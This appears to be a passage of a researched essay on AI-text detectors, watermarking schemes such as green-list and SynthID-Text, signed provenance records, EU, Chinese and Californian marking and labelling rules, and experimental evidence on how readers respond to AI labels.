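*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures for peer reviews that people wrote in 2017 or earlier and a model then polished. Pangram classed 3.1% of the polished reviews as "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%. The two studies' figures differ partly because Saha and Juneja's team told the model to preserve the structure and content, and didn't count a "mixed" verdict as a false accusation. Simple Grammarly-style grammar corrections rarely led to false accusations. Prompts that didn't tell the model to preserve the content led to more of them, because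 the model sometimes added new points.

Even a 3% false positive rate is high for a large conference. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had polished their text with a model, that rate would have produced about 2,250 wrongful accusations.

Saha and colleagues also warn that people may have partly written some of the 21% of ICLR reviews that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated. Polishing with AI can explain only a little of that share. If all the other reviewers had polished their reviews and Pangram had flagged 3.1% of those, about 19% of reviews would still have been machine-generated. Reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes could account for more, and it is unclear how to classify those.

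Whether a detector is right to flag a review polished by a model depends on the rule, so a better detector would not settle such cases. The flag is correct if the rule bans all use of models, but it is a false accusation if the rule allows polishing. Some rules depend on facts that leave no trace in the wording, such as whether the reviewer read the paper. Detectors that return "mixed" or estimate the amount of editing describe the text more fully, but someone still has to decide how much editing to allow.

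The percentages are also easy to misread. In 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS ran Pangram on 969 submissions to the position paper track, and 273 scored 100%. Pangram divides a paper into passages and reports the share that it flags as containing AI-generated text. A score of 100% therefore means that it flagged every passage, but much of the wording could still be the authors' own. The organisers rejected 178 papers, after also considering authors' declarations of AI use and checking for suspicious submission patterns. A paper that was only polished with AI is unlikely to have most of its passages flagged by chance, but if something about the author's style triggers the detector, it may do so in every passage.

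### Uses that can and cannot tolerate errors

Spam filters also make mistakes, and hardly anyone thinks email providers should turn them off. A wrongly filtered message goes to a folder where the recipient can find it, see at once that it isn't spam, and correct the filter. Nobody has accused the sender of anything. But a reader who looks at a page wrongly flagged as machine text usually can't tell that the flag was wrong, so a detector's mistakes may go unnoticed for years unless someone tests it on texts of known origin.

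Search engines could still use a detector's score as one of many ranking signals, since a mistake would only lower a page's rank a little. Developers who clean training data can discard 1% of the human text without much harm, provided the lost texts aren't concentrated in one dialect or group of writers. Communities that delete suspected machine text take a greater risk, but a person whose post is wrongly deleted doesn't usually lose a job or a degree as a result.

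Detection errors matter least when measuring trends, because researchers can correct for them, as Visokay and colleagues did. If a detector catches a share *d* of machine texts, wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, and flags a share *q* of the whole collection, the true machine share is (*q* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*). A detector that catches only 60% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones can therefore still give a good estimate. If it flags 20% of a large collection, the true share is about 32%. But if *d* had fallen to 60% from 95% without researchers noticing, they would report a share of about 20%. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) also measures at the group level, on a small scale, using Pangram to describe a course's essays as a group and never to judge or grade a student.

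A correct average doesn't help an author who is wrongly accused. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, discusses a prize story in the magazine *Granta* that Pangram had flagged. The magazine stood by the story. The Guild points out that an author can lose a contract and a reputation over a false positive, and some writers say they have changed their style so as not to sound like AI. Some software disguises machine text to avoid detection. Test results vary widely on how often this works, but when it does, an honest student who asked a model to polish an essay is more likely to be flagged than a cheating student who used the software.

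Institutions that have to judge individuals need other evidence. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and disclosed use of AI, and asking authors to explain their work. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) adds keystroke logs and recordings of the writing session. A student can supply some of this, but whoever wrote an unfamiliar web page usually can't or won't.

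A platform that automatically labels a named author's article "AI-generated" is publicly accusing the author, so it needs much stronger evidence than a search engine needs to move the same article down a few places.

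## Watermarks and provenance records for text

A watermark can provide stronger evidence than a detector because the company that runs the model adds it deliberately. But watermarks and signed provenance records both need the company's cooperation, and neither helps identify the large amount of unmarked machine text already online.

### The green-list scheme

The best-known text watermark comes from a 2023 paper by John Kirchenbauer and five colleagues at the University of Maryland. It adds a small bias to the model's random choice of each token:

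1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key, a long number that only the company knows.
2. It uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part. The split looks random, but the same token and key always produce the same one.
3. It raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so that the model leans towards them.
4. The model picks a token, and the software makes a new split for the next one.

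Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would fit equally well. Suppose the model gives each word a 50% chance and only "grey" is green. The scheme multiplies the weight of green tokens by *e*^δ, where δ (delta) sets the strength of the bias. If δ is 1, the multiplier is about 2.7, and the chance of "grey" rises to 73%. When a different word comes before it, "grey" may be red, so it doesn't become conspicuously common across the text.

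To test a text, someone with the key goes through it token by token, recreates each split and counts the green tokens. The tester doesn't need the prompt or the model. The result is a score:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens tested, *G* is the number of those that are green, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that is green in each split. A person writing without the key hits green tokens only by chance, so unmarked text should contain about γ*T* of them. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text. The score *z* is the number of standard deviations by which *G* exceeds the count expected by chance.

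Suppose half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and 65% of the tokens in a marked passage are green. A 200-token passage then has 130 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so *z* is about 4.2. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 unmarked passages would score that high. With the same green share, a 50-token passage has a *z* of only 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked passages would reach. At this green share, *z* equals 0.3√*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so a score of 4 requires at least 178 tokens.

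These error rates are calculated, whereas a detector's depend on which human texts it was tested on. People who don't have the key can't systematically favor green tokens, however they write, so the test should wrongly flag learners of English no more often than anyone else. This is an advantage over detectors. The calculation assumes that each token is independent evidence. If a contract repeats one phrase forty times, the test would count the same chance green token forty times, so a careful tester counts repeated sequences only once.

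### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published a different method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. The software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, and the same token can come up more than once. It then puts the candidates through a knockout tournament. In each round, the key and the few preceding tokens determine a random-looking score for each candidate, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances. The software breaks ties at random.

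The simplest version has one round, two draws and scores of 0 or 1. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are again equally likely, and the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0. "Grey" then wins unless both draws are "overcast", so its chance is 75%. In other contexts the scores are reversed, and the chance of "grey" is 25%. Averaged over contexts, "grey" keeps the 50% the model gave it, and the same is true for any starting probability. The green-list scheme lacks this property; with δ at 1, a word with a 90% chance against a single rival would average about 88%.

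The tester looks up the scores of the tokens in the text and averages them. Unmarked text averages 0.5, while text from the one-round tournament averages 0.625 when every choice is between two equally likely tokens. Real systems use more rounds, each with its own scores, to get more evidence from each token.

Google tested the method on live traffic by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses and, as Anthropic reports, found no statistically significant difference. In a controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. These results are good evidence that the mark doesn't make ordinary answers noticeably worse, but they don't show how often it can still be detected after users edit an answer and post it somewhere.

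Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. It belongs to a family of methods, dating to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which the key changes only the source of randomness for picking words.

### What weakens a mark

Every text watermark needs places where the model has more than one plausible next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right. If the model gives that word a 99.9% chance and it is red, a bias of δ = 1 toward green words raises the chance of all other words together from 0.1% to less than 0.3%. In tournament sampling, nearly every candidate would be "Mathematica", so the winner would reveal nothing about the key.

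Factual passages, quotations and computer code therefore carry a weaker watermark than stories or opinion pieces. Suppose the model has no real choice for half the tokens in a passage, and the rest are green 65% of the time. The overall green share is then 57.5%, and reaching a score of 4 takes 711 tokens instead of 178. Short factual answers, such as how long cooked rice keeps, are the hardest to watermark, and readers also have the least protection from mistakes in them.

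Rewriting weakens the mark because it replaces words that the model chose. Under the green-list scheme, each change also affects the next token, whose green list depended on the replaced word. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, about 56% of positions keep both their original token and the one before it. Tokens at the other positions are green by chance half the time.

| Passage, with γ = 0.5 | Tokens | Green share | *z* |
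|---|---|---|---|
| Marked and unedited | 200 | 65% | 4.2 |
| Marked but short | 50 | 65% | 2.1 |
| Half the tokens leave no choice | 200 | 57.5% | 2.1 |
| A quarter of the tokens replaced | 200 | 58.4% | 2.4 |

Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's tests of its own watermark also showed that editing can weaken it.

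The same mechanism makes watermark tests less likely than detectors to flag human writing that a model has only corrected. When Claude fixes the grammar of a human draft, nearly all the words remain the author's, and the corrections may be too few for the test to detect. Detectors sometimes flag such writing. A heavier rewrite by Claude would leave a detectable watermark, though, and the test can't distinguish it from a text that Claude wrote from scratch.

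Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, points out that marks that survive editing are open to *spoofing*, in which somebody changes what a text means without destroying the mark. Suppose a chatbot writes a long leaflet that correctly warns against taking more than four tablets a day, and somebody changes "four" to "fourteen". The leaflet still tests as the chatbot's work, so the company behind the chatbot may be blamed for the dangerous advice.

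### Signed records

A signed provenance record is much harder to forge. The software that creates a file computes a *hash*, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the hash in a record with a statement such as "made with Claude" and signs the record with a private key. A reader's software checks the signature with a matching public key, then recomputes the hash to see whether the file has changed. Anyone can do this without knowing the private key. Unlike a *z* score, the result is certain, provided nobody has stolen the private key.

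The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and camera makers and photo-editing programs already use it. A text document can carry the record inside its file if the file format supports it. For plain text, the standard provides a way to encode the record as invisible Unicode characters.

Provenance records are easily lost. If somebody copies three paragraphs from a signed document into an email, the record stays in the file. A record stored as invisible characters in plain text can be copied along with the complete text, but many programs strip those characters out, and a person who copies only the middle of the text may miss them. Even if the characters survive, correcting one comma changes the text's hash, so the record no longer matches.

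Puccetti concludes that no single method meets all the EU's requirements. People can misuse robust watermarks by editing the text around them, while signed records are hard to forge but easy to remove. Combining the two helps, but someone can still delete the signed record from the tablet leaflet and change the dose, leaving a valid watermark and no record to reveal the change.

A signature shows only who made a statement, not whether it is true. For example, a publisher could sign a record saying that a person wrote an article, but readers would still have to take the publisher's word for it.

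### The European marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and to make the output detectable as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Article 50(4) separately requires visible labels from some of those who publish the output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026).

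The Act requires only that marking be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing it is voluntary, but according to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, providers that don't sign must show that they comply by equally adequate means.

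The Code generally requires two layers of marking, a watermark and signed metadata, because neither meets all four requirements alone. The news technology body IPTC notes that the Code doesn't name C2PA, but thinks no other technology fits the Code's description of signed metadata. For free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, one layer is enough because the text can't carry metadata, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A generated document in a format that supports metadata needs both layers.

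Providers have to watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. This threshold is sensible, since it is close to the 178 tokens needed for a score of 4 in the green-list example. Law firms differ on what the Code requires for shorter text. Freshfields writes that very short text needs no watermark, whereas Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes looser reliability requirements for the watermark. Either way, the EU rules will do little to identify machine-written product reviews and comments, because so many are shorter than 200 tokens.

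The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude source code from the marking duty, including comments that are an integral part of it. They also exclude machine-to-machine messages that no person sees. If an AI agent passes notes to a second agent, which then writes a report for a human reader, only the report needs a mark. The duty is meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, so there is little reason to mark text that no person reads.

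Another exception covers standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the user's material. Under the guidelines, this includes grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation. Summaries need a mark, as do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Providers may still mark more than they have to. A translation by Claude carries a watermark because Claude chooses every word of it. A hospital's accurate vaccination advice, translated into Somali by Claude, could therefore test positive for a watermark even though the guidelines don't require one.

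### Who can read the marks

The European guidelines require providers to mark their output and to make a means of detection available to people who may come across it. A company that marked its output but kept the detector to itself would not comply.

Access to detection tools is still limited. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview of its text detector for eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations. Some companies that need to check their own output can also use it. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, researchers get access first. The law firm PLMJ reports that the Code restricts less reliable tools, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists.

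Caution about opening detectors to the public is reasonable. An untrained user might treat a weak score as proof, and someone trying to remove a mark could use an open detector to check whether it was gone. But ordinary readers can't test a web page they wonder about. For now, they benefit only if a newsroom, search engine or platform with access checks for them, and the guidelines encourage but don't require platforms to preserve marks and help people identify them.

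Separate keys for each provider are another obstacle. Anthropic's detector can recognise only Claude's mark, so somebody with an unfamiliar text would have to try every provider's detector, and the false alarms would add up. Twenty detectors that each wrongly flagged one human text in a thousand would together flag about 2% of human texts, a higher false-alarm rate than that of the best style-based detectors.

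The Code therefore requires providers to make watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can agree on a standard way to send queries to the right detector, put a readable signpost in the content, share a single detector, or use another method that works as well. A signpost will be difficult for plain text because it would have to survive copying, as the watermark does. Puccetti describes a central service that would first look for a signed record and, if there was none, send the text to every participating provider. This would be convenient, but it would also show the text to many companies that had nothing to do with it.

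The Commission would eventually prefer detectors that run on the reader's own device. With the two watermarks described above, the detector would have to contain the secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could forge marks or reliably remove them. Until someone solves this problem, making detectors widely available will weaken the evidence they provide to some extent.

### Which models mark their text

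By early December 2026, Anthropic had listed text watermarks for 19 Claude models, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. They apply worldwide because, the company says, it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit them to one region. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if the user changes certain settings, such as *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of tokens is.

OpenAI has been more cautious. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the company's watermark, textGrain, covers eligible users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union, while business customers who build on its models can turn it on anywhere in the world. Text from a ChatGPT user in the United States therefore has no such mark by default, even if it is read in the EU. Google uses SynthID in Gemini and has released the text watermark as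 open-source software (InfoQ, 2026).

On 18 November 2026, the European Commission's list of organisations that had signed the Code included 103 signatories to the section for providers, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signing is a commitment and doesn't show that a company's watermark already works. The model developers xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list, but they still have to obey the Act when they offer AI systems in the EU.

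The largest gap comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The software that picks the tokens adds watermarks like those above, and whoever runs it can leave that step out. A developer can try to train a model to produce the pattern by itself, but a user can weaken the pattern with further training. European law doesn't close this gap, because Article 50 places no marking duty on providers of bare open-source models, though it does on a company that builds a chatbot on such a model and offers it in the EU.

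Anyone who wants to deceive readers can therefore choose a model that doesn't watermark its output. Watermarks should work better on careless users who paste a chatbot's answer into a website. But a content farm that isn't trying to hide anything may still produce unmarked text because an open-weight model is cheaper or because nobody switched the watermark on. Watermarks will probably be most common in text from people who use the leading chatbots directly, many of whom have done nothing wrong.

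### China and California

China's rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible notice in or beside generated text and a machine-readable statement in the metadata of generated files. The statement identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

Chinese platforms have much more to do than European ones. They must check uploaded files for the metadata and add a notice for readers if they find it. If a file has no metadata but the user declares it AI-generated, the platform marks it as possibly generated. If it has neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform finds other signs of AI, the platform marks it as suspected AI content. Users can ask a provider for output without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at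 least six months.

For text, this system depends heavily on users' honesty. A user who copies a paragraph into a post leaves the file's metadata behind and can delete the visible notice. The platform then has only the user's declaration and its own detector, which makes errors on short or polished text. The European approach handles copying better because the mark is in the words, but somebody has to look for the mark and tell readers the result, so the Chinese approach is better at informing them.

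California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for checking them, but it does not cover text. The legislature moved the starting date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European duty. Some Californians still get watermarked text because Anthropic chooses to apply its mark everywhere, but the company could change that policy.

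### What a found or missing mark shows

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than not finding one. Suppose 24% of 10,000 texts are machine-written, the estimated share for web pages in August 2026. Suppose also that a quarter of these carry a watermark that a tester can still detect, and that the tester accepts only scores above 4, which about 1 in 30,000 human texts would reach by chance.

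The tester will flag 600 of the 2,400 machine-written texts and most likely none of the 7,600 human ones. About one in 2,500 flagged texts will be human-written. Of the 9,400 unflagged texts, 1,800 (19%) are machine-written, so failing to find a mark lowers the chance of machine origin only from 24% to 19%.

The detector in the earlier example had the opposite strength. At the same share of machine-written text, 3% of its flags were wrong, but only 1.6% of the texts it left unflagged were machine-written. Watermarks are therefore better evidence that a particular text is machine-written, while detectors are better for estimating how much machine-written text there is or removing most of it from a collection.

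The 19% figure also holds only if nobody is trying to hide the use of AI. In a dispute over cheating or fraud, the person under suspicion had a reason to choose an unmarked model or rewrite the output, so a missing watermark is no evidence of a human author. A platform that put a "written by a person" badge on every text without a watermark would mislead its readers and would give the most help to people who try hardest to deceive them.

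A watermark in a text is strong evidence that a model supplied some of the wording, unless somebody forged the mark. Anthropic warns that it is not fully conclusive proof of where the text came from, because Claude may have translated or summarised somebody else's work, and other people may have changed the text since. The mark also doesn't identify the user. A university that finds one in an essay has good reason to ask the student about it, but not to assume that the model supplied the argument.

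## What labels tell readers and when the law requires them

Readers can't see a watermark, and few will run a detector, so most will see evidence of a text's origin only if somebody turns it into a label. The fourth premise of the argument for item-by-item measures is that acting on such evidence does more good than harm. Labelling is a mild way to act on it, because the text stays where it is and readers decide what to make of the label.

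### Fisher's argument for labels

Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, argues that social media platforms should enforce a duty to label synthetic content, meaning any text, image, audio or video that generative AI has produced. Fisher appeals to readers' interest in believing what is true and disbelieving what is false, and to their interest in knowing when they are dealing with the expression of a human mind.

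On the first interest, Fisher argues that synthetic content is more often inaccurate, is more convincing when inaccurate, and goes wrong in ways that call for different checks. Fisher accepts that the accuracy point is weaker for text. People use face-swapping apps to show things that never happened, but they want accurate answers from a search engine, and developers try to provide them. The point about convincingness also differs for text. People trust photographs because a camera records light, and fake photographs exploit that trust, but no device records events as sentences. Still, Fisher cites early evidence that models write more persuasively than most people.

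The best reason to label AI-generated text is that readers need to check it differently. People judge human speakers by their expertise and motives. Someone who bluffs usually wants something, such as to impress, and listeners can watch for that. A model that invents a reference has no such motive, so a reader who knows a model wrote the page would do better to look up the references. Few people know which checks suit machine text, but Fisher is cautiously optimistic that they will learn, just as they learned to judge one another without understanding how minds work. This may be difficult because some models invent references far more often than others, as Topaz and colleagues found, and an "AI-generated" label doesn't name the model.

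The second interest is easiest to see with art. Most people would think differently of *Emma* if they learned that a model had written it. The same interest applies to opinions. If bots flood a forum with calls for proportional representation in the UK, readers may discount them because bots have no say in how a country votes. Fisher adds a more speculative worry about assertion. People can inform one another because enough speakers mean what they say, and readers who can't tell people from machines may stop expecting sincerity from anyone.

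Fisher makes one large exception, for someone who pastes ChatGPT's words into a post as their own view. Fisher treats the words as part of that person's expression and sees no argument for labelling them. This fits the second interest but not the first, because a reference that a model invented is still fake after a person adopts the text containing it. The exception would be more convincing if it covered only people who had checked the text and would take responsibility for it.

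Fisher also discusses the practical objections that users will forget to label things or lie about them, and that many texts will carry no watermark that could expose them. Fisher replies that the argument for labelling gives platforms a reason to persevere. That reply is weak if incomplete labelling misleads people, and Fisher acknowledges that readers may trust labels too much and take unlabelled fakes at face value. Platforms would also have to pay to build the system, and users would have to spend time applying and reading the labels. Fisher doesn't compare labelling with other uses of the money, and leaves it to experiments to show whether readers respond in ways that justify labelling.

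### Belief in true and false text

A label could help readers tell true text from false, or it could make them trust all labelled text a little less. That loss of trust helps only if labelled text is less accurate than readers had assumed.

Early results suggested that labels reduce trust in general. Altay and Gilardi (2024) reported that people found headlines labelled "AI-generated" less credible even when the headlines were accurate. *Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) attributes this partly to people taking the label to mean that AI had done everything.

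Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested an AI label on a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteers in most such experiments. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". These readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the others did, the same average drop as if one reader in six had marked it down by a point and the rest hadn't reacted.

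The label also made people less interested in learning about the policy, but no less likely to support it and no more worried about misinformation in general. The label had less effect on the accuracy ratings of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, though Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. When they ran the experiment in mid-2024, 53% of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the label's effect may be smaller now that more people know about it.

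This experiment didn't compare true and false articles, so it can't show whether labels help readers tell them apart. Lin and Zhang (2026) made that comparison in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showing 433 people in China eight posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four gave correct information about food safety or disease, and four repeated rumours that scientists had debunked. The survey software decided at random whether each post carried a red notice, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The notice made correct posts less credible and false posts more credible, so readers became worse at telling them apart.

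The result is alarming, but the choice of posts could explain some of it. Lin and Zhang picked correct posts that test readers rated above 3.5 out of 5 and false ones that they rated between 1.5 and 2.5. A notice that only made people less sure of their judgement would pull both groups of ratings towards the middle. The experiment doesn't show that a label makes a convincing falsehood more believable, and convincing falsehoods matter most. With only eight posts, the result may also depend on peculiarities of a few of them.

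Li, Yang and Yu found that labels made no significant difference to credibility on average, but they had only 236 participants. If half of them saw a label and the ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, an experiment of that size would miss an effect as small as the British one about three times in four.

Labels probably reduce trust in text slightly, whether or not the text is true, and there is no good evidence that they help readers tell true from false. A small, uniform loss of trust would suit text that is slightly less reliable than readers had assumed. But it would lead readers to trust a hospital's accurate translation less than they should, and they would still trust a page with an invented dosage far too much.

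Labels that warn about a post's content seem to work better against misinformation than labels that only disclose AI origin. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews research on social media labels, cites a comparison in which notices of AI origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Labels that warned of harm were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. But somebody has to judge the content before attaching such a warning, and evidence of origin can't replace that judgement.

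### Whether labels weaken persuasion

If machine text is unusually persuasive, as Fisher fears, a label should put readers on their guard. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, using AI-generated messages about four policies, such as importing prescription drugs and paying college athletes. The 1,601 participants were all American (*AI-generated arguments are persuasive, even when labeled*, 2026). Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label.

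The labels didn't change how persuasive the messages were. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that participants' views shifted by almost 10 percentage points and that most participants believed the label they saw. So they hadn't simply ignored it. The word "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI, but the plain label in the British experiment didn't reduce support for basic income either.

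This may be reasonable. Readers can weigh an argument for themselves, so who wrote it should matter less than it does for a factual claim they can't check. The result counts against both the fear that labels will make people ignore good arguments and Fisher's hope that labels will protect readers from persuasive bad ones.

### What disclosure costs writers

Disclosing AI use can damage a writer's reputation even when readers think no less of the text. Rae (2024), in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions*, showed people news, travel advice, health information and jokes, and attributed each item to a person, a person with AI assistance, or an AI. People were less satisfied and felt more negatively about the creator when they thought AI had played a part, but they didn't judge the content differently.

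People had written all of these texts, so every mention of AI was false. The experiment therefore also shows how human authors can lose goodwill when a detector wrongly flags their work.

This penalty gives writers a good reason not to disclose their use of AI, and may be one reason why so few astronomers and newspapers do. It falls on someone who admits to having a model polish their English, but not on someone who publishes a generated article and says nothing. A strict disclosure rule that nobody could enforce would probably harm honest non-native speakers the most, since they use models more often.

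Adding detail to a label doesn't prevent the loss of trust. *Unspectacular Feed* also describes research on news disclosures that covered human oversight and accountability as well as the use of AI. People said they preferred the detail, and it made them check sources more, which is what a label should achieve. But it also reduced their trust and the number who subscribed. Publishers therefore have a commercial reason to disclose as little as the law allows, even if their readers would benefit from more detail.

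Suspicion of AI use can hurt publishers that haven't used it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Demand for the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed the picture was AI-generated, even when it was real. Labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about the picture. This gap in demand may overstate the effect of suspicion, because people who already distrust an outlet may be more likely to think its pictures are AI-generated.

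### Items without a label

Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled items. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that attaching warnings to some fake headlines made people think the headlines without warnings were more accurate. Readers seem to assume that unmarked items were checked and passed. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when participants are told how the labelling works.

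Labelling only some AI images can also make unlabelled images seem more authentic. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users six AI images and six real photographs in imitation posts, and asked whether the events in them had really happened. One group saw no labels. In two other groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations, and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, also finds that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

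The side effect is partly good, because some unlabelled images are real and deserve more trust. In the German experiment, trust in the three labelled images fell by a total of 0.81 standard deviations. If trust rose equally for all unlabelled images, it rose by a total of about 0.16 for the three unlabelled AI images and about 0.32 for the six real photographs. The labels therefore did more good than harm. With more than five unlabelled AI images for each labelled one, the added trust in unlabelled AI images would outweigh the drop in trust in labelled ones, unless the side effect shrinks when labels are rare. It probably does, but nobody knows by how much.

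Researchers have apparently not yet demonstrated this effect for AI labels on text. The closest evidence comes from Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people Airbnb profiles written by human hosts and said that an AI had written some of them. Participants placed less trust in the profiles they thought were machine-written, but only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and machine profiles. Readers may therefore judge labelled text by comparison with the text around it, but the study doesn't show that the other profiles gained trust. Lin and Zhang's experiment can't show this either, because it mixed labelled and unlabelled posts but had no group that saw the posts without any labels.

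Most machine-generated text online carries no label, so a reader who assumed that a person wrote any unlabelled text would often be wrong. The research programme AlgoSoc gave this as one reason for preferring a quality label, which would describe how a publisher used AI and what safeguards it applied.

### The European duty to label text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires deployers (people or organisations that use an AI system professionally) to disclose that a text is AI-generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The watermarks and metadata that Article 50(2) requires from providers don't satisfy this duty, because readers must be able to see the notice without a tool.

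The European Commission explained how it reads these terms in its guidelines of 20 July 2026, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. An internal company newsletter doesn't count. A text informs the public if it aims to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety, the environment, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate publicly.

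The definition is broad enough to cover a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease. It leaves out most advertisements and product descriptions, unless they make claims about something like health or safety. The duty also doesn't apply to a chatbot's news summary if only the person who asked for it can see it.

Fisher would have put platforms in charge of enforcement, but the Act puts the duty on the deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI system to produce the text. Platforms that only host other people's posts are not deployers, and neither are people who use a chatbot for purely personal purposes. As a result, much of what people post on social media falls outside the rule. A publisher outside the EU is covered if it foresees that its text will reach readers there.

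### The editorial exception

A publisher doesn't need to label a text that has undergone human review or editorial control, as long as a person or organisation holds *editorial responsibility*, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it.

Under the guidelines, review means that someone with relevant knowledge has deliberately examined the substance of the text and checked the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so. Correcting the spelling is not enough, and neither is a policy that nobody applies or a review by a second AI system. If a model substantially rewrites the text after the editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies. The identity and contact details of whoever is responsible should also be easy to find.

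Four of the guidelines' examples show how the conditions work together.

| Text | Matter of public interest | Reviewed, with someone responsible | Needs a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary of a newspaper article on a town council's decision, unreviewed | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI-edited newspaper article under the editor-in-chief's control | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI-generated fantasy novel | No | Doesn't matter | No |
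| Self-published AI book on climate change, unreviewed | Yes | No | Yes |

The council summary needs a label even though a person wrote the article it summarises, because the model may have introduced a mistake. If an editor checks the summary against the facts and the newspaper takes responsibility for it, it no longer needs a label, although the wording is still the model's. The climate book needs a label because neither its publisher nor the online shop that sells it had a competent person review it.

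The law protects little of Fisher's second interest, as the fantasy novel shows. Many readers would want to know whether a person had written a novel, and members of a fan-fiction forum might care about that more than anything else. But the duty covers only text that informs the public, so these readers have to rely on publishers' honesty or the forum's own rules.

The hospital's vaccination advice in Somali is a harder case. The guidelines list human-reviewed translation as an example of exempt text, which suggests that an unreviewed translation about public health needs a label even if it is accurate. A small hospital may have nobody who reads Somali well enough to review the translation. A label seems reasonable there, since the hospital doesn't know whether the translation is right, but the label might put off some readers who have no other source.

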